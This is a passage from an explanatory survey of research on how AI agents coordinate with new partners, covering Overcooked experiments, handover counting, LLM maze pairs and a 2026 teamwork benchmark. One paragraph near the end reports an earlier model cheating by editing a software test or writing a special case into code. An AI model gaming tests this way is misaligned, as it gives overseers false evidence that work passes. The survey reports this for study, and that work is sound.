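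- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe. It can also signal for nothing, for instance by putting an ingredient on a counter, but only a partner who knows the code will understand.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button. The cooks do find out whether a delivery was correct, so they could build up a code by trial and error during the game.
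- Demo Cook has neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook has to show what is wanted by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives scores for the simple versions, first with copies and then with strangers. Wrong deliveries lower the score, so it can fall below zero.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with added positions | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
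| Grounded Coordination | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |

The added positions barely help when the cooks need a code. In recordings of the games, self-play agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. With a new partner, they stall or keep delivering the wrong soup.

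In Demo Cook, however, the added positions removed about 60% of the gap, a larger share than in Coordination Ring, so the old and new layouts do not divide neatly into tests of familiarity and tests of coordination. A partner can understand what an onion in the pot means without any prior agreement, which may be why wider practice was enough to make sense of it.

The last column is a warning against judging agents by the size of the drop. In Demo Cook, fictitious co-play lost only 21 points with strangers, but it had only 22 to lose. (The researchers used a fairly small pool of training partners, and think a larger one might have helped.)

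### Practice in many places, trouble with new partners

The foraging experiment in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* suggests that unfamiliar situations are not the only reason agents do worse with new partners. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions still did much worse with partners they had not trained with. When two agents head for different goals, one has to give way, and the researchers infer that self-play agents form conventions about such conflicts even when they train in varied surroundings.

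They found signs of the same thing in Overcooked. In one position in Coordination Ring, an agent stands in the bottom left corner with an onion. Some agents trained across many kitchens go up and walk clockwise, while others go right and walk anticlockwise. The researchers also measured how much the agents' choices differ in the same positions, where zero means all eight agents behave alike. Over the five standard kitchens, agents trained across many kitchens averaged 0.299, while the self-play agents used for fictitious co-play, each trained in one kitchen, averaged 0.309. Training across many kitchens made choices more alike in Coordination Ring (0.245 against 0.384), but not in general.

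This doesn't quite refute the account in *OvercookedV2*. An agent that always plays with a copy of itself seldom sees its partner standing on the other goal, no matter how many maps it has practised on. Starting games from positions saved in mixed pairings would give it that experience.

Even then, a tie could remain, for example if the two agents start on different goals. One training run may settle on player one moving across, and another on player two doing so. When agents from the two runs play together, either both move or both wait. Trying the saved positions in the foraging game would show whether this happens.

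### Tasks that need little cooperation

Wang and colleagues suggest that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages show little difference between training methods because their designs are too simple. Plain self-play does well in both, which they take as a sign that it easily learns most of the skills needed with unfamiliar partners.

But cooperation is optional in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make and serve soup alone, and required in Forced Coordination, where neither can. Forced Coordination just gives the cooks essentially one way to work together.

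Wang and colleagues found larger differences between methods when they used kitchens with more options. In one, Bothway Coordination, both sides have onions and pots, but only one side has the dishes and the serving counter. In another, Blocked Corridor, a passage wide enough for only one cook joins the two halves. Adding more recipes to three of the old layouts also widened the differences, and a larger pool of training partners clearly helped only in those layouts with the added recipes.

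A layout that fails to separate methods can still produce a drop with new partners. In *OvercookedV2*, ordinary self-play agents lost 61 points with new partners in Forced Coordination, where some pairs failed completely. Self-play agents lost nothing with new partners in Asymmetric Advantages, but separately trained MEP agents did very badly together on that layout in the state-blocking study. Whether a layout tests cooperation therefore depends partly on the agents playing it.

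### Counting who helps whom

A more direct approach is to record how much the players rely on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) describes each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if one makes true a fact that the other requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.

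They call the interdependence constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must eventually contribute to the goal, such as an onion that goes into a soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. In Overcooked, this amounts to counting useful handovers.

The study compared Counter Circuit, where one cook can manage alone, with Forced Coordination. Thirty-six students, five of them in a pilot, played with agents trained by four methods. The table gives average results for the human-agent teams. "Ignored" is the share of handovers the human offered that the agent did not take up.

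| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Useful handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Useful handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Points and useful handovers were correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score does not reliably measure cooperation where cooperation is optional.

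The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is nearly automatic, because every soup there needs three onions and a dish passed from the other side. That makes four handovers for 20 points, or one for every five. Dividing each agent's points by five gives almost exactly the number of handovers in the table, so the new measure adds very little information beyond the score in that kitchen.

In Counter Circuit, counting useful handovers does add information to the score. When paired with their own copies, COLE and HSP both scored 120 points, but COLE made 10.2 useful handovers and HSP made 1.8. With human proxies, HSP's score rose to 160 with only 4.5 handovers. Its score didn't drop with the new partner, even though the two players mostly worked separately.

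Agents that make few handovers may still be coordinating well. Two cooks who each make soup and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, but the measure doesn't count this. Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with a bonus for useful handovers. These agents made more of them but scored about the same, which suggests that handovers weren't worth many points.

The agents' failure to respond is more worrying when a partner depends on them. In another Counter Circuit test, a scripted partner kept passing onions across the counter and left the cooking and serving to the agent. COLE ignored 89% of these onions and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and fictitious co-play ignored all of them and scored nothing.

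HSP and fictitious co-play may have scored zero because they could not cope with cluttered counters, an unfamiliar position for them, rather than because they misread an offer of help. *OvercookedV2* reports that when people left plates on several counters, the trained agents from the 2019 study would stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

### Language models alone and in pairs

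A language model can attempt many team tasks alone, so researchers can check whether it has the ability before they test it with a partner. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this for 32 models with small mazes drawn in text. Each model faced three conditions:

1. Alone, with the whole map.
2. Alone, with two copies of the map that each hide about half the squares but together show everything.
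3. With a copy of itself, each holding one of the half-maps. The two can talk in any way they like for up to 50 turns, but must agree on every move.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route to the goal and b is the remaining distance from the last valid position, so reaching the goal gives a score of 1.

About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a whole one, so they had trouble combining the information even when working alone. Nearly all of them did worse again in pairs. Each partner was a copy of the same model, so a weaker partner cannot explain the drop. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. The start and goal squares have the same coordinates in either order, so the mistake was not obvious.

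Playing with a copy is therefore a different test here than in Overcooked. Self-play agents have practised together for millions of steps, whereas two copies of a language model have the same training but have never rehearsed this task. A copy need not even be the best available partner. Claude Sonnet 4's teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 scored higher than either of those models did with its own copy, though the differences were within the margin of error. (Sonnet 4 did worse with its own copy. The two sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program could not follow.)

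In pairs of different models, results depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

In a further experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a copy of the weaker model replaced it. That message substantially raised the weak pair's score. o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not reveal the route, but it did explain how to name the squares. Bringing in o3 later, to rescue a game that two weak models had started, helped less. The weak models could therefore solve mazes better than they did when they opened the conversation themselves.

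Some of the drop may come from the longer procedure that pairs follow. A model working alone proposes a whole route and gets a chance to review it, while a pair has to agree on one move at a time. Having a single model solve the two half-maps one move at a time would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

The gap was not inevitable even in 2025, since GPT-5 lost almost nothing when it worked with its copy, including on larger mazes.

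### A control with a well-behaved teammate

Newer models still have trouble when a teammate is difficult. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as reporting misconduct, handling conflict and taking over someone else's work. Each task in their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it passes this way count towards its score. In the second, it works in a team with a scripted teammate that behaves well. In the third, the scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut.

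The scripted teammate has a fixed set of lines. Other language models label each message from the model under test, for instance as complying or challenging, and the label determines which line comes next. A program checks the outcome.

| Model | Tasks passed alone (of 240) | Score with well-behaved teammate | Score with difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 |
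| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1 | 39.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 |

All 18 models scored lower with the difficult teammate than with the well-behaved one, by 20 to 47 points. The well-behaved teammate is an important control, especially for the weaker models. With that teammate, gpt-oss-120b failed about a third of the tasks it had passed alone. Without the control, those failures would have counted against its handling of difficult people. Some of them are probably due to luck, because each model attempted the solo version only once and may have passed tasks it usually fails.

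In the conflict tasks, the model has to divide resources with a teammate in the way that is worth most to the two of them combined. The five leading models found the best split every time when working alone, 84% of the time with a reasonable teammate, and 14% of the time with one who pressured them, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. Neither an inability to solve the task nor the general difficulty of teamwork explains the drop from 84% to 14%.

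This failure is smaller than it sounds, though, because the deals they accepted under pressure were still worth 95% of the best total on average.

Other results suggest that models sometimes simply overlook a problem. Some tasks test whether a model takes the initiative to help a colleague who needs help but has not asked for it. In a closer study of these tasks, three leading models stepped in 92% of the time on a quiet working day and 72% on a busy one. Missing a colleague's problem because there is a lot to read differs somewhat from seeing the problem and doing nothing. Over the whole benchmark, however, at least 45% of failures came after the model had shown that it recognised the problem.

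A scripted teammate makes the comparison fair because it provokes every model in the same way, but the drop is measured with only that teammate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real teammates vary more. The size of the drop also depends on the well-behaved version used for comparison, since a more helpful version would make the drop look larger.

Small changes to what a model receives from its predecessor can have a large effect. In some of the takeover tasks, an earlier model had cheated by editing a software test. The edited test remained in 17 of 18 runs, but in only one of 18 when the new model also received a record of the changes. The record helped much less when the earlier model had cheated by writing a special case into the code, which remained in 22 of 24 runs without the record and 16 of 24 with it.

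### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if the evaluator changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner plays badly | Train a best response to the same partner | The best response also scores low |
| The agent lacks the ability | Test it alone with all the information, or with a well-behaved partner | It fails there too |
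| The positions are unfamiliar | Save positions from games with the new partner and let the agent play on from them with its own copy | It still does badly |
| The task needs little cooperation | Replace the partner with one that stands still, out of the way | The score hardly changes |
| The conventions clash | Write two versions of one partner that are equally skilled but follow different conventions | The agent does well with only one of them |

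Suppose an agent scores 200 points with a copy of itself and 80 with a new partner. The best response to that partner scores 150, so 50 points of the 120-point drop come from the partner's limits, and the agent could have earned the other 70. The evaluator then retrains the agent from positions that a separate group of agents produced, and it scores 120 with the same partner. Unfamiliar positions account for at most 40 of the 70 points, because retraining may also have changed the agent's conventions. The remaining points, at least 30, come from clashing conventions and anything else the agent failed to learn.

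Suppose the original agent also scores 60 when its partner stands still. Then a working partner adds only 20 of its 80 points, compared with 90 of the best response's 150 if that agent would also score 60 with an idle partner. The original agent earns most of its 80 points without its partner's help, which can't be inferred from the drop from 200 to 80 alone.

The partner with two conventions is often the control that takes the least compute, because it requires no retraining. But evaluators have to know which conventions matter in the game, and in a large kitchen they may learn this only by watching agents fail.
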